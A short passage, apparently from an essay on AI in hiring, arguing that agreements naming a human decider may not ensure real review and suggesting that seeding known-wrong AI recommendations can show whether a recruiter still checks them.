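Company agreements on AI have the same problem. They record who is supposed to decide, but a recruiter who must confirm each rejection may confirm all of them. If she rarely overrules the system, it may be accurate, or she may have stopped checking. An employer or a works council could test whether she is checking by adding some recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many she overrules.
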